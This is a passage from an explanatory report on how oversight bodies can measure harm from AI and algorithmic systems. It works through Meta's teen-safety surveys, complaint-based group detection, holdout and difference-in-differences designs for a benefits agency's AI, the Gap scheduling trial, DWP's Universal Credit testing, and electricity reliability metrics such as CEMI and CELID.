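Mosseri also said that most of the explicit images came through private messages, and that Meta has to consider users' privacy when reviewing them. That is a good reason to survey teenagers instead of reading a sample of their messages, since they can describe what they received without anyone at Meta opening it.

### What the 2026 court cases added

The deposition put the 19% figure on the public record, nearly five years after the survey. It also revealed that about 8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, on Instagram. Mosseri said the company doesn't share survey results "in general".

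Whether Meta kept all such data is disputed. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, quotes a Meta researcher who wrote, "I was told we need to delete the data and not analyze it", and added that surveys could no longer ask about emotions. Mosseri replied that the researcher was mistaken and that Meta still had data from the survey. The group objects, correctly, that Meta could have kept some of the data and deleted the rest, but that possibility doesn't prove that Meta deleted any.

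In March, a Meta data scientist told a New Mexico jury that content banned by the company's rules makes up 0.35% of what teenagers see on Instagram (Dinzeo, 2026). That would be three or four items a week for someone who views 1,000 a week. In August, lawyers for 29 states presented internal documents to a federal jury in California and argued that they showed teenagers were more likely than adults to see harmful content (MLex, 2026). The 2021 survey is at least roughly consistent with this, since users aged 45 and over had the lowest rates on 21 of the 22 issues.

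Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion less than ten days into the trial, before the California jury could weigh the evidence. Meta agreed to restrict teenagers' late-night access and daily time on its apps, and admitted no wrongdoing.

An oversight body shouldn't need a lawsuit to learn what users told an operator. It could commission the survey itself and keep the raw answers, with the operator supplying only a random list of users to invite. It should also fix the core questions for several years, so that no one can soften them after an unwelcome result.

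### When AI measures prevalence

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence, and that its upcoming reports would reflect this. The next report gives new prevalence figures, but Meta doesn't say in the overview whether AI produced them.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes one way to gather this evidence. A program draws a random sample of views every day, with risky and widely seen content more likely to be picked. A language model labels each item according to the written policy, and the developers check its labels against a set with known answers. An item that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much in the calculation, which corrects for the oversampling.

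This makes daily figures practical, and the same sample can be used for breakdowns. But when violations are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can greatly distort the measured prevalence. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and the model catches every violation but also wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless views, the measured prevalence would be about 0.2%.

Human labelling has the same weakness. Instagram's figure for adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributed the increase to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples, so users may have been seeing the same amount of nudity as before.

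AI adds the risk that enforcement and measurement share a blind spot. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and it may well be right. But if a similar model also labelled the samples used to measure prevalence, any kind of image that both models failed to recognise would stay on the site uncounted. People should therefore keep labelling a random part of the sample, and Meta should run the old and new methods side by side for a few months. Even with better labelling, the figure would exclude private messages.

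### Who complains

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a survey or a dashboard. But they are a poor measure of how common a problem is, because the number of complaints depends on how easy it is to complain and whether people expect complaining to help.

The wording of a reporting form can greatly affect what users report. According to Tsuji, teenagers rarely chose the option "I was bullied or harassed" during Bejar's first period at the company. When his team offered phrases that teenagers used themselves, such as "someone is making fun of me", teenagers did choose those. A dashboard would have shown a rise in reported bullying, although only the form had changed.

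Bejar's daughter reported sexist comments on Instagram, got either no reply or a message that the comments didn't break the rules, and eventually gave up. In the 2021 survey, the most common reaction to a bad experience was to block or mute the account, followed by closing the app. Complaints can therefore fall because people have given up on making them. They can also rise for reasons unrelated to the system, for instance after a television programme explains how to complain.

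Appeals are also limited as evidence because people must know about the decision, understand why it might be wrong and meet a deadline. Only 18% of the Medicare refusals for skilled nursing led to an appeal, and the success rate of those appeals can't be applied to the refusals that nobody appealed. Some decisions can't be appealed at all, and a household that the AI overpays has little reason to object until the agency asks for the money back.

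### Finding a harmed group from individual reports

Even so, the pattern of complaints can reveal which groups are doing badly. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the population. The proof behind their method comes down to this:

group's share of reports ÷ group's share of population = relative harm × relative reporting

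Relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm, divided by the average. It includes mistaken reports, so a group's complaints about correct payments raise its figure.

In the paper's example, a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and no group over-reports by more than a factor of 1.25, so the group's relative harm must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4. The same ratio would arise at the payments agency if irregular earners were 5% of households but sent 8.75% of the complaints. If they make at most 1.25 times as many complaints per wrong payment as the average household, their error rate is at least 1.4 times the average, which is at least 2.8% when the index is 2%.

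This method doesn't require the agency to recheck any payments, only to know who complained and how large each group is. But the 1.25 is an assumption that the reports can't confirm. If irregular earners could plausibly complain 1.75 times as readily as others, the same data would be consistent with no extra harm.

The agency should also base the population share on everyone who applied. If it counts only households it currently pays, suspending thousands of irregular earners shrinks their share of the population, and the ratio rises even with no new complaints.

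The test runs as reports arrive. One version keeps a score for each group, which works like the gambler's stake in an e-process. The score rises when a report comes from that group and falls when it comes from someone else.

### The vaccine and mortgage tests

Dai and colleagues first tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. They defined 29 groups by age and sex, ran the program on the reports in the order they had arrived in 2021, and set it to flag any group whose share of reports was more than twice its share of vaccinated people. The betting version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which would have been on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Studies published later confirmed that the risk is highest for young men.

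This result on real data is impressive, but it benefits from hindsight. The researchers selected only reports that mentioned myocarditis, and in early 2021 someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' published case studies could have prompted that suspicion.

The mortgage test was harder and used 2019 American loan applications to three large lenders, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Harm meant being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints database existed, so the researchers simulated who would report a refusal and ran each version in 100 random orders. The table gives averages for the betting test, which flagged a group when its share of reports was above 1.2 or 1.8 times its share of applicants.

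| Who reports a refusal | Reports before first alarm (1.2) | Relative harm of flagged group | Reports before first alarm (1.8) | Relative harm of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test correctly identified groups that were worse off, even when most of the reports came from people whose refusal might have been justified. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test 11 to 26 times slower. The method allows retesting at higher thresholds, so it makes sense to start with a low one. A quicker version that relies on an approximation was less dependable. With a threshold of 1.6 and reports mostly from people with weak finances, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an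 average relative harm of only 1.05.

### When the harmed group stays quiet

In the mortgage simulation, a person's chance of reporting depended only on their finances, so a young Black applicant and an older white one with the same finances were equally likely to report. Real groups may differ in how much they trust an agency, how well they speak its language and how much they fear losing what they have. According to the formula, these differences can hide serious harm.

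Suppose 300 of the 5,000 irregular earners (6%) get a wrong payment, and 20 of them complain. Among the other 95,000 households, 1,710 get a wrong payment and 380 complain. Irregular earners then make up 5% of households and 5% of the 400 complaints, so the ratio of the two shares is exactly 1. Their error rate is about three times the average, but those who get a wrong payment are about a third as likely to complain, so the test never raises an alarm, no matter how many complaints are collected.

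An alarm from this method is therefore useful evidence, but the lack of one hardly shows that a group is doing well. The agency can partly fix this with its random rechecks. When staff find a wrong payment, they can look up whether that household had complained. If only one in 15 irregular earners with a wrong payment had complained, 20 complaints would suggest about 300 wrong payments. Estimating that share with any precision would take many months of rechecks, but even a rough estimate would show that this group's complaints have to be multiplied by a much larger number than everybody else's.

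### Linked records

Landlords, courts and hospitals often record a household's rent arrears, evictions and hospital admissions after the agency has lost contact with it. If an approved body links these records to everyone who applied for a payment, including people the AI refused or suspended, it can follow households that gave up on the payment as easily as those that still receive it. Affected people can also assemble records themselves, as the Uber drivers did through their data requests.

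Linked records are especially useful for finding harm that the rules allow. The family that runs out of money every other month might well appear in a landlord's records of unpaid rent.

The drawback is that an evicted household is counted as not evicted if the match fails. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 irregular earners were evicted during the year, a rate of 4%. The agency matches names and addresses to court records, but people in insecure housing move often and it has old addresses for some of them. If it finds only 120 of the 200, the measured rate is 2.4%. For households with regular earnings and settled addresses, the match might find nearly every eviction. The comparison would then understate the gap between the groups, because unstable housing itself makes evictions harder to find. The linking body can estimate how many it misses by tracing a random sample of households by phone or in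 person.

Records also contain only what an institution noticed. If a family moves in with relatives before the landlord goes to court, it has lost its home, but court records will not show an eviction. Only a survey is likely to detect the loss.

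## Finding out whether the system caused the change

Suppose surveys and landlords' records show a rise in missed rent payments in the year after the benefits agency brought in its AI.

| Households that missed a rent payment | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 with irregular earnings | 8% | 14% | +6 points |
| 95,000 others | 3% | 4% | +1 point |

The two groups have clearly diverged, but the AI may not have caused this. In a recession, casual workers often lose shifts before salaried workers lose their jobs, which could widen the gap under any payment system. A new rule that cut payments to seasonal workers could also widen it, and caseworkers would have applied that rule just as the AI did.

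The AI's effect on irregular earners is the difference between the 14% and the figure the same households would have had with an alternative, such as caseworkers. If that figure is 10%, the recession added two points and the AI added four. Nobody can observe that 10%, because those households had the AI. Four designs can estimate it, and the most trustworthy is a holdout.

### Holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that the agency leaves out of the system, or out of a change to it. Suppose the agency picks 10,000 households by lottery, and caseworkers keep setting their payments. The recession and the new rule affect these households and the rest alike, so any difference in arrears beyond chance comes from the AI. A holdout also works when the AI's decisions alter the outcomes it predicts, because the difference between the groups includes the effects of those decisions.

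The agency has to compare households by the group the lottery put them in, even if some later switched. Researchers call this "intention to treat". If staff moved the hardest cases from the AI back to caseworkers, comparing households by whether the AI or a caseworker set their payment would make the AI look better than it is.

A holdout can measure the effect on a subgroup if it includes enough of that subgroup's members. A 10% lottery would hold out about 500 of the 5,000 irregular earners. If 10% of those held out miss a rent payment, against 14% of the 4,500 with the AI, the four-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so it is probably real. Across all 100,000 households, the same harm raises arrears by only 0.2 points, which the agency would miss because the margin of error is 0.4 points. Holding out half of the irregular earners would cut their margin to about 1.8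 points. Only 500 irregular earners report by phone, so a 10% lottery would hold out about 50 of them, and the margin for that group would be about nine points.

The agency would be experimenting on poor families who can't realistically opt out whether it ran a trial or launched the AI for everyone at once, but a full launch would make it much harder to find out if the AI hurts them. In a trial, held-out households also keep the service they already had and the same legal entitlement. These points justify a trial only while there is real doubt about which service is better, so the agency should announce the trial and set a rule in advance for stopping it early. It should also correct any wrong payment it finds, in either group.

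Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says it already runs large randomised trials of how it delivers key services (DWP's *evidence and evaluation strategy 2025*, 2025), although some people doubt that a government can randomise welfare.

A harder practical problem is that the groups can affect each other. If the AI handles 90% of the work, caseworkers have more time for the held-out households, who may then get better service than anyone had before. The problem is worse for donated livers, because a liver that goes to one patient can't go to another. Randomising whole offices or regions reduces this problem but leaves far fewer units to compare.

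### Staggered introduction

If the agency intends to give every office the AI eventually, it can randomise the order. Five of its 20 offices might start each quarter, and until the last group starts, analysts can compare offices that have switched with offices that haven't. After that no comparison group is left, so this method can detect effects that appear within months but would miss harm that takes two years to develop.

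Introducing the system to offices in random order is easier to defend than a holdout, since agencies can rarely train everyone at once and some offices would have to wait anyway. Managers may want to start with the best-prepared offices, though, which would ruin the comparison. Offices that aren't ready can opt out before the draw, but the results then apply only to offices that were ready.

The design is weaker for subgroups. Households served by the same office share a manager and a local job market, so 5,000 irregular earners in 20 offices provide much less information than 5,000 independent cases. If nearly all of these earners live near two offices, the agency is in effect comparing two places.

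Analysts can also go wrong by comparing offices that have just started using the AI with offices that already use it. Only offices that haven't started yet are a fair comparison. Suppose the AI puts an office's arrears one point above their usual level in its first quarter of use and two points above in its second. The northern offices start in January and the southern ones in April. Between the first and second quarters of the year, arrears rise from one point above usual to two in the north, and from zero to one in the south. Because both rise by one point, an analyst who uses the north as the comparison for the south would conclude that the AI had no effect.

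### Just above and below a threshold

Many systems act when a score passes a cut-off. If the AI suspends every claim with a risk score above 0.70, households at 0.71 and 0.69 are probably very similar, but only those at 0.71 go unpaid. Analysts can fit a trend line to arrears on each side of the cut-off and measure the jump between the lines at that point to estimate the effect of suspension. Amsterdam's welfare model, which flagged applications scoring above 0.56, could have suited this design.

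The agency must have kept everyone's scores, including those of people it left alone, and nobody must be able to move a score across the line. Nothing else should change at 0.70. If the same score also triggers a home visit, the jump measures the combined effect of the visit and the AI's decision. Staff who override the AI make the comparison less clear, and analysts then have to compare people by score instead of by what staff did.

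This design is the easiest to justify ethically, because nobody is treated differently for the sake of research. Its main limitation is that it measures the effect of a suspension only on borderline cases. It can't show how suspension affects a household with a score of 0.95, or whether the system as a whole is better than caseworkers.

The comparison also uses only the cases near the line. If there are 400 households on each side, with 15% in arrears above the line and 9% below, the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, even before allowing for the trend lines. For a subgroup with 40 households on each side, the margin would be about 14 points, which is too wide for most purposes.

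### Before and after, with a control group

When the AI has already reached everyone, the agency may have to compare itself with a similar agency that doesn't use one. The calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, with the AI) − (after − before, without it)

If arrears among irregular earners in the other agency's area went from 9% to 11%, the AI's estimated effect is (14 − 8) − (11 − 9), or four percentage points. The two areas can start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if arrears would have changed by the same amount in both without the AI. Analysts can't prove this, but they can check whether arrears in the two areas changed by similar amounts in earlier years. Even if they did, a local factory closure in the year of the launch would distort the estimate.

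For a subgroup, the control group has to contain the same kind of people. Using the agency's own regular earners as controls would give (14 − 8) − (4 − 3), or five points, and wrongly attribute part of the recession's effect to the AI. This design uses existing records and withholds nothing from anyone, so an oversight body can order such a study years later.

Without a control group, as in the study of Uber's drivers, a before-and-after figure is weak evidence of cause. DWP told MPs in October that benefit fraud had fallen to 2.2% from a peak of 3.0% in the year to March 2022, and that this "demonstrates" the strength of its controls, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The controls may well have helped, but a comparison that starts from a peak will usually show a fall, and this peak came during the pandemic.

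### The Gap experiment

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised trial of new scheduling practices at the clothing retailer Gap. The trial ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Nineteen stores got the new practices and nine were controls.

Gap's scheduling software kept producing rotas in every store during the trial, and managers in the treated stores often overrode them. The trial therefore compared the usual way of making rotas with a steadier one. It did not test an AI, and it can't show how staff would have fared without the software.

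All Gap stores had just begun publishing rotas two weeks ahead and stopped using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel hours beforehand. Treated stores added five practices: an app for swapping shifts, standard start and end times, more regular shifts for each person, a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week for a core team, and extra staff when the researchers' analysis suggested this would raise sales. Only 13 of the 19 treated stores needed the extra staff.

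Store managers agreed to take part before they knew which group they would be in. The lottery covered only 25 of the stores, because three that had helped develop the practices stayed in the treated group. Start dates weren't random either, since they depended partly on managers' preferences.

| Result | With the new practices | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts that started or ended at least 15 minutes off the published time | 41% | 46% |
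| Standard deviation of a worker's scheduled weekly hours, final quarter | under 6 hours | nearly 7 hours |
| Part-timers who could easily anticipate their weekly hours | 71% | 63% |
| Staff who had a say in which days they worked | 75% | 66% |
| Average hours worked per week, second quarter of 2016 | 18.3 | 19.9 |

Schedules became more predictable and somewhat less volatile. Most people didn't get more work, though about half of part-timers wanted it. The exception was the core team of 77 people, whose average week rose from 21 hours to 26. That figure is a simple before-and-after comparison of people managers had picked. About half of staff answered the survey. The first row compares weeks with and without the new practices, so its "without" column includes weeks from treated stores before they started.

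Workers' hours remained very unstable. The average coefficient of variation of a worker's weekly hours was 0.71, and the new practices cut it by 4% for someone of average seniority and by 6% for someone with about four years' service. Williams and colleagues tested whether newer staff's hours had become less stable as a result, and found no sign of it. In a chart of one treated store's 21 part-timers, average hours are fairly steady while individual hours vary widely, so a dashboard of store averages would not have shown most of the remaining problem.

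#### Productivity and the two sales figures

*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reports that productivity rose by 5.1%, because sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%. This is an intention-to-treat estimate, so it counts every store in its assigned group, however well the managers carried out the scheduling practices. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* reports that the estimate rises to 16.4% after adjusting for how far stores complied. The simplest such adjustment divides the effect by the compliance rate, which would imply compliance of about 31%. The 5.1% is the safer figure for a company deciding whether to ask its managers to adopt the practices, because it includes stores where managers didn't carry them out.

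The 2018 report put the rise in sales at 7%, more than twice the published 3.3%. The 7% is the rise in median sales during the intervention, estimated with a difference-in-differences analysis that also adjusted for factors such as customer traffic. The published figure is an intention-to-treat effect. Both could be correct, because a median can move much more than an average, and the different methods probably explain most of the gap.

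The 3.3% rise in sales is a better figure to quote than the 7%. The 2018 report also gives a 5% rise in sales per hour of labour, so a 7% rise in sales overall would have required about 2% more hours. But the published analysis found that labour fell, and the 2018 report found that staff in treated stores worked somewhat less.

#### What customer traffic explained

Changes in customer traffic explained only about 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours at Gap, although retailers commonly say that unstable hours are unavoidable because customers come and go. Store managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed deliveries and promotions at short notice and sent executives on visits. One manager had to add 100 to 150 hours of work with four days' warning.

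The 30% figure comes from ordinary records, not from the random assignment. Head office did not necessarily cause the other 70%, because staff fall ill and forecasts can be wrong. But the figure is a useful check on an operator who attributes all the instability to demand, and an oversight body could ask any company that schedules by algorithm for the same calculation.

### What a perfect trial can't show

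Suppose the benefits agency runs a flawless trial with an enormous number of households, and 90% do well in both the group with the AI and the group without it. The average effect is zero. The AI may have changed nothing for anyone, or it may have harmed one household in ten and helped another one in ten.

Every household belongs to one of four types, according to how it would fare each way.

| | Would do well with the AI | Would do badly with the AI | Total |
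|---|---|---|---|
| Would do well without it | Fine either way | Harmed | 90% |
| Would do badly without it | Helped | Struggling either way | 10% |
| Total | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The trial reveals the totals but not the four cells inside, because each household gets only one of the two treatments. Everyone in the "harmed" cell does badly with the AI, and only 10% of households do, so the share harmed can't be above 10%. It could be zero if the same 90% do well either way. With p₀ as the share who do well without the system and p₁ as the share who do well with it:

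lowest possible share harmed = the larger of 0 and (p₀ − p₁)

highest possible share harmed = the smaller of p₀ and (1 − p₁)

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits these limits to a 2004 paper by Gadbury and colleagues. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that nothing narrower is possible from the trial data alone, and shows how to improve on them with information about people from before the trial. The method is to work out the limits separately for each kind of person and add up the results. In two invented versions of the agency's trial, 90% of all households still do well either way:

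| What the agency knows | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall 90% and 90% | 0 | 10,000 |
| The share of irregular earners doing well falls from 90% to 70% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 households have heavy debts, and 20% of them do well either way | 0 | 4,000 |

In the second row, a fall of 20 points among 5,000 households means that the AI must have harmed at least 1,000 of them, although gains elsewhere keep the overall average the same. In the third row, only 2,000 of the indebted households would have done well without the AI, so it can have harmed at most 2,000 of them. Only 2,000 of the other 90,000 households do badly with the AI, so it can have harmed at most 2,000 of those, which makes the maximum 4,000 in total. Splitting the data by group raises the lower limit when it reveals a group whose average got worse, and reduces the upper limit when the groups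 differ in how likely they were to struggle anyway.

Kallus estimated limits on the share of people harmed by a policy change, using a French trial in which jobseekers received standard services, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months, so a policymaker might well have approved it. The averages alone were consistent with the switch harming nobody. Including jobseekers' characteristics raised the lower limit above zero, so some people must have lost out. The limits remained wide because those characteristics didn't predict very well who would find work.

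Even then, nobody can identify every person who was harmed. In *Individual Treatment Effect*, Zhang and Richardson (2025) describe the same obstacle for predictions about one individual, which must allow for every combination of outcomes that fits the trial. The agency could get a single number by assuming that the AI never makes anyone worse off, but whether it does is what the agency is trying to find out.

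Payment errors are an exception, because the agency can run the AI and the old method on the same case file and compare both amounts with the correct one. It can then count exactly how many payments the AI got wrong that the old method would have got right. It can't do this for rent arrears, because each family receives only one of the two payments.

### The Universal Credit live test

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that DWP is testing an AI model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review, and that DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. DWP's staff and contractors had checked more than a million claims by March 2025, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), and DWP aims to save £13.6 billion through the reviews by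 March 2030.

DWP doesn't appear to have published a design for the test, so there is no evidence that it uses any of the four. An MP had asked how many claims AI models referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how both rates differed by protected characteristic. In its October parliamentary answer, DWP said it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", but gave no rates, leaving MPs without figures on who gets selected. That statement is compatible with the live test, because a review checks whether a claim is correct and is separate from a fraud investigation.

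The department's record with its older model, which checks requests for Universal Credit advances, isn't encouraging. Schofield (2025), the department's top civil servant, told MPs in a letter (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*) that DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests were fraudulent. The model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. Schofield argued that better controls overall had prevented far more fraud, and cited estimates that fraud was £20–85 million in 2021-22 and £0–60 million in 2024-25. Those ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen, and there was no control group to show what caused any fall.

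Evidence from claimants is also limited so far. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who had been through a review. Interviews like these can reveal problems that DWP never thought to measure, but they can't show whether the model's choices leave people better or worse off than the existing method would.

A holdout would be fairly easy here. DWP could randomly split eligible claims into two halves, let the model choose which claims to review in one half and the existing method choose in the other, and carry out the same number of reviews in each. Reviewers shouldn't know which method picked a claim. DWP would then compare money corrected, payments stopped and rent arrears across everyone in the two halves, including people neither method picked. Comparing only the reviewed claimants would be misleading,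 because the two methods pick different people, who might have fared differently even without a review.

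## What to put before the oversight body, and when to act

Trials take months, and in the meantime an oversight body has to decide from a short report whether to step in. Electricity regulators have long had the same problem. Their standard measures are averages over all of a power company's customers, and many regulators now also ask for counts of the customers who fare worst.

### Average outages and badly served customers

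The two main averages are SAIDI (System Average Interruption Duration Index) and SAIFI (System Average Interruption Frequency Index). Michigan's *Distribution System Reliability Metrics* gives the formulas:

SAIDI = total minutes customers spent without power in a year ÷ number of customers

SAIFI = total times customers lost power in a year ÷ number of customers

An outage that hits 500 homes counts 500 times in SAIFI.

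*Customer-Focused Reliability Metrics* (Small, 2026) recommends reporting two measures of the worst-served customers beside these averages. CEMI (Customers Experiencing Multiple Interruptions) is the share of customers with many outages, and CELID (Customers Experiencing Long Interruption Duration) is the share who spent a long time without power. A number after the name gives the threshold, so CELID-8 is the share without power for eight hours or more in a year.

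Suppose a power company serves 90,000 customers in a town and 10,000 in the countryside. In the first year, every town customer has one 90-minute outage. In the countryside, 8,000 customers each have three outages totalling six hours, and 2,000 each have six outages totalling ten hours. The company then upgrades the town's network, so only half of the town's customers lose power the next year. It also trims fewer trees along rural lines, and the number of rural customers with six outages rises to 5,000.

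| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| SAIDI | 121.8 minutes | 88.5 minutes |
| SAIFI | 1.26 outages | 0.90 outages |
| CEMI-5 | 2% | 5% |
| CELID-8 | 2% | 5% |

Both averages improved by more than a quarter, while the number of customers who had six outages more than doubled. Small points out that a company can often improve its averages most by investing where most of its customers live, even if service there is already adequate.

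The company could still defend its choice, because it prevented 45,000 interruptions in the town and added 9,000 in the countryside, a net reduction of 36,000. The regulator can't tell from the worst-served counts whether that trade was fair, but without them it wouldn't know the company had made one.

A third average, CAIDI, is SAIDI divided by SAIFI and gives the average time to restore power. In this example it rose from 97 minutes to 98, although outages became rarer and customers spent less time without power. The company prevented mostly short outages, so the remaining ones were longer on average.

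### How regulators use the counts

Small counts about fifteen US jurisdictions, plus British Columbia, that require at least one customer-focused measure. The thresholds vary widely. Washington, D.C. uses CEMI-3 and Delaware uses CEMI-8, while Michigan asks for the full range, from customers with no outages to those with more than ten.

Even the definition of CEMI varies. Small describes CEMI-4 as covering customers with "four or more" outages, but elsewhere defines CEMI as covering those with "more than" the number in its name. JEA, the public utility in Jacksonville, Florida, counts customers with six or more outages in its CEMI-5. Any report should therefore print the definition next to the figure.

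JEA has used CEMI-5 since 2014 to decide where to send crews to trim trees, replace poles and inspect transformers. As results improved, it tightened the threshold to CEMI-4. Another Florida company, FPL, used CEMI-3 to choose where to automate its network, and the share of customers over that threshold fell from more than 5% in 2014 to 3% in 2020. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of that fall came from the targeting. But a count of the worst-served customers has a practical advantage over an average, because the company has to identify the customers it counts.

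Massachusetts collected both counts for about a decade without setting targets for them. Connecticut requires thresholds of three, five, seven and nine or more outages, and uses such measures to set its first priorities for investment.

California's utilities regulator requires companies to list the worst 1% of their circuits (the local lines that serve groups of customers) each year, explain the causes and describe what they are doing about them (CPUC, 2026). All but a small fraction of persistently bad circuits leave the list within five or six years, which is a long time for the customers they serve. A circuit's average can also hide a badly served street. A 2026 decision requires finer geographic data, partly to show whether disadvantaged communities have worse service.

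Regulators often calculate these measures with and without "major event days", roughly the worst two days in a typical year. Leaving those days out stops one storm from distorting the trend. But CELID usually excludes them too, so a family that spent four days without heating in a storm might not appear in the count of long outages. Michigan publishes its averages both ways. A benefits agency that wants to treat the month of a botched software update as exceptional should also publish its figures with and without that month.

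### Who lost power in the Texas blackouts

In a planned power cut, the operator chooses who loses power, so unequal outages can result from its decisions as well as from the weather. In Texas during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, grid operators ordered rolling blackouts, which should spread a shortage evenly by switching areas off in turn.

Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, estimated how long the outages lasted in each census tract of Harris County, which includes Houston. They couldn't get outage records, so they used drops in mobile phone activity. The mean was 4.2 days, but outages lasted less than a day in half of the tracts and more than seven days in a quarter.

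Across all tracts, the researchers found no significant difference by income or ethnicity. But among tracts where the outage peaked at 70% or more, the poorest quarter waited about three days longer on average than tracts with higher incomes. Tracts where more than 80% of residents were Hispanic waited 2.7 days longer, but that gap could have been due to chance.

This is suggestive evidence at best. The researchers narrowed their search after the full comparison found nothing, and they tested several groups. Phone activity also falls when people leave home, although it closely tracked outage data in a hurricane the same year. Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues (2025) state without qualification in *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* that the storm disproportionately affected low-income households, but the Harris County data support only a narrower claim about the worst-hit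 tracts.

### A 2026 index for large blackouts

Storms are also hard to summarise because a few enormous blackouts dominate any total. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, propose an index that uses logarithms:

SALEDI = (1 ÷ number of years) × sum of ln(M ÷ threshold) over all large events

M is the customer minutes lost in an event divided by the total number of customers the company serves. An event counts as large if M reaches the threshold. An event at 10 times the threshold adds 2.3 to the sum, one at 100 times adds 4.6, and one at 1,000 times adds 6.9.

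For five American utilities, two to five years of event data were enough to estimate the index to within about 10%. Without the logarithm, a utility that needed two years of data would need about 200.

But the index understates the worst events, since a blackout 100 times the threshold counts only twice as much as one 10 times the threshold. Each utility also has its own threshold, so scores aren't directly comparable between utilities. And because SALEDI averages over customers, M is the same whether everyone loses power for 100 minutes or 1% of customers lose it for 10,000 minutes (nearly a week). A regulator would also need CELID for the storm days.

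### Summaries that limit how far gains cancel losses

A benefits agency has several ways to summarise outcomes so that gains for some households don't hide losses for others. Suppose it follows five households before and after a change to its AI, and records each household's lowest monthly income of the year.

| Household | Earnings | Worst month before | Worst month after | Problems after the change |
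|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Regular | £1,400 | £1,700 | None |
| B | Regular | £1,300 | £1,600 | Repeated wrong payments |
| C | Irregular | £1,200 | £1,400 | Long wait for a decision |
| D | Regular | £1,100 | £900 | Low income, missed rent |
| E | Irregular | £1,000 | £600 | Low income, missed rent, repeated wrong payments |

The ordinary mean rises from £1,200 to £1,240, although D and E are much worse off.

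The **worst-group value** is the lowest of the groups' averages:

worst-group value = smallest of (average of group 1, average of group 2, …)

Irregular earners have the lower average both times, and their average falls from £1,100 to £1,000. This drop shows some of the harm, but C's gain still offsets half of E's loss within the group, and the average for regular earners hides D's loss.

A **tail average** ignores groups and takes the mean of the worst-off people:

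tail average = total for the worst-off share of people ÷ number of people in that share

For the worst two of the five, it falls from £1,050 to £750. Banks use the same calculation to measure how large losses are once they exceed value-at-risk.

The **geometric mean** includes everyone but gives more weight to proportional losses at the bottom:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean falls from £1,192 to £1,155. Gains can still cancel losses, but they have to be larger. If A's worst month had risen to about £1,990 instead of £1,700, the geometric mean would have returned to its old level, even with D and E no better off.

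The **Alkire–Foster method**, which the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed to measure poverty, counts people who have several problems at once. The agency sets a threshold for each problem and decides how many problems make a household badly off:

score = share of people who are badly off × average share of the problems they have

D has two of the four possible problems and E has three, so both meet the cut-off of two and count as badly off. The score is the share of households that are badly off (0.4) multiplied by the average share of problems those households have (0.625), which gives 0.25. If no household had more than one problem before the change, the earlier score was 0. Gains for A cannot offset E's losses in this score.

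| Summary | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | £1,200 | £1,240 | Better |
| Worst-group value | £1,100 | £1,000 | Worse |
| Tail average, worst two | £1,050 | £750 | Worse |
| Geometric mean | £1,192 | £1,155 | Worse |
| Alkire–Foster score | 0 | 0.25 | Worse |

### What each summary costs

The worst-group value exaggerates problems when there are many small groups, because at least one will usually look bad by chance. It also gives the agency little reason to care about the second-worst group, which can get much worse before it affects the number.

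A tail average depends on few people. In a survey of 2,000 households, the worst 1% is 20 households, and mistakenly recording one family's £600 income as zero would lower the average by £30. The average is far noisier for outcomes as uneven as blackouts, which is why Ahmad and Dobson rejected a plain tail average. But a tail average creates better incentives, because any improvement for people in the tail counts.

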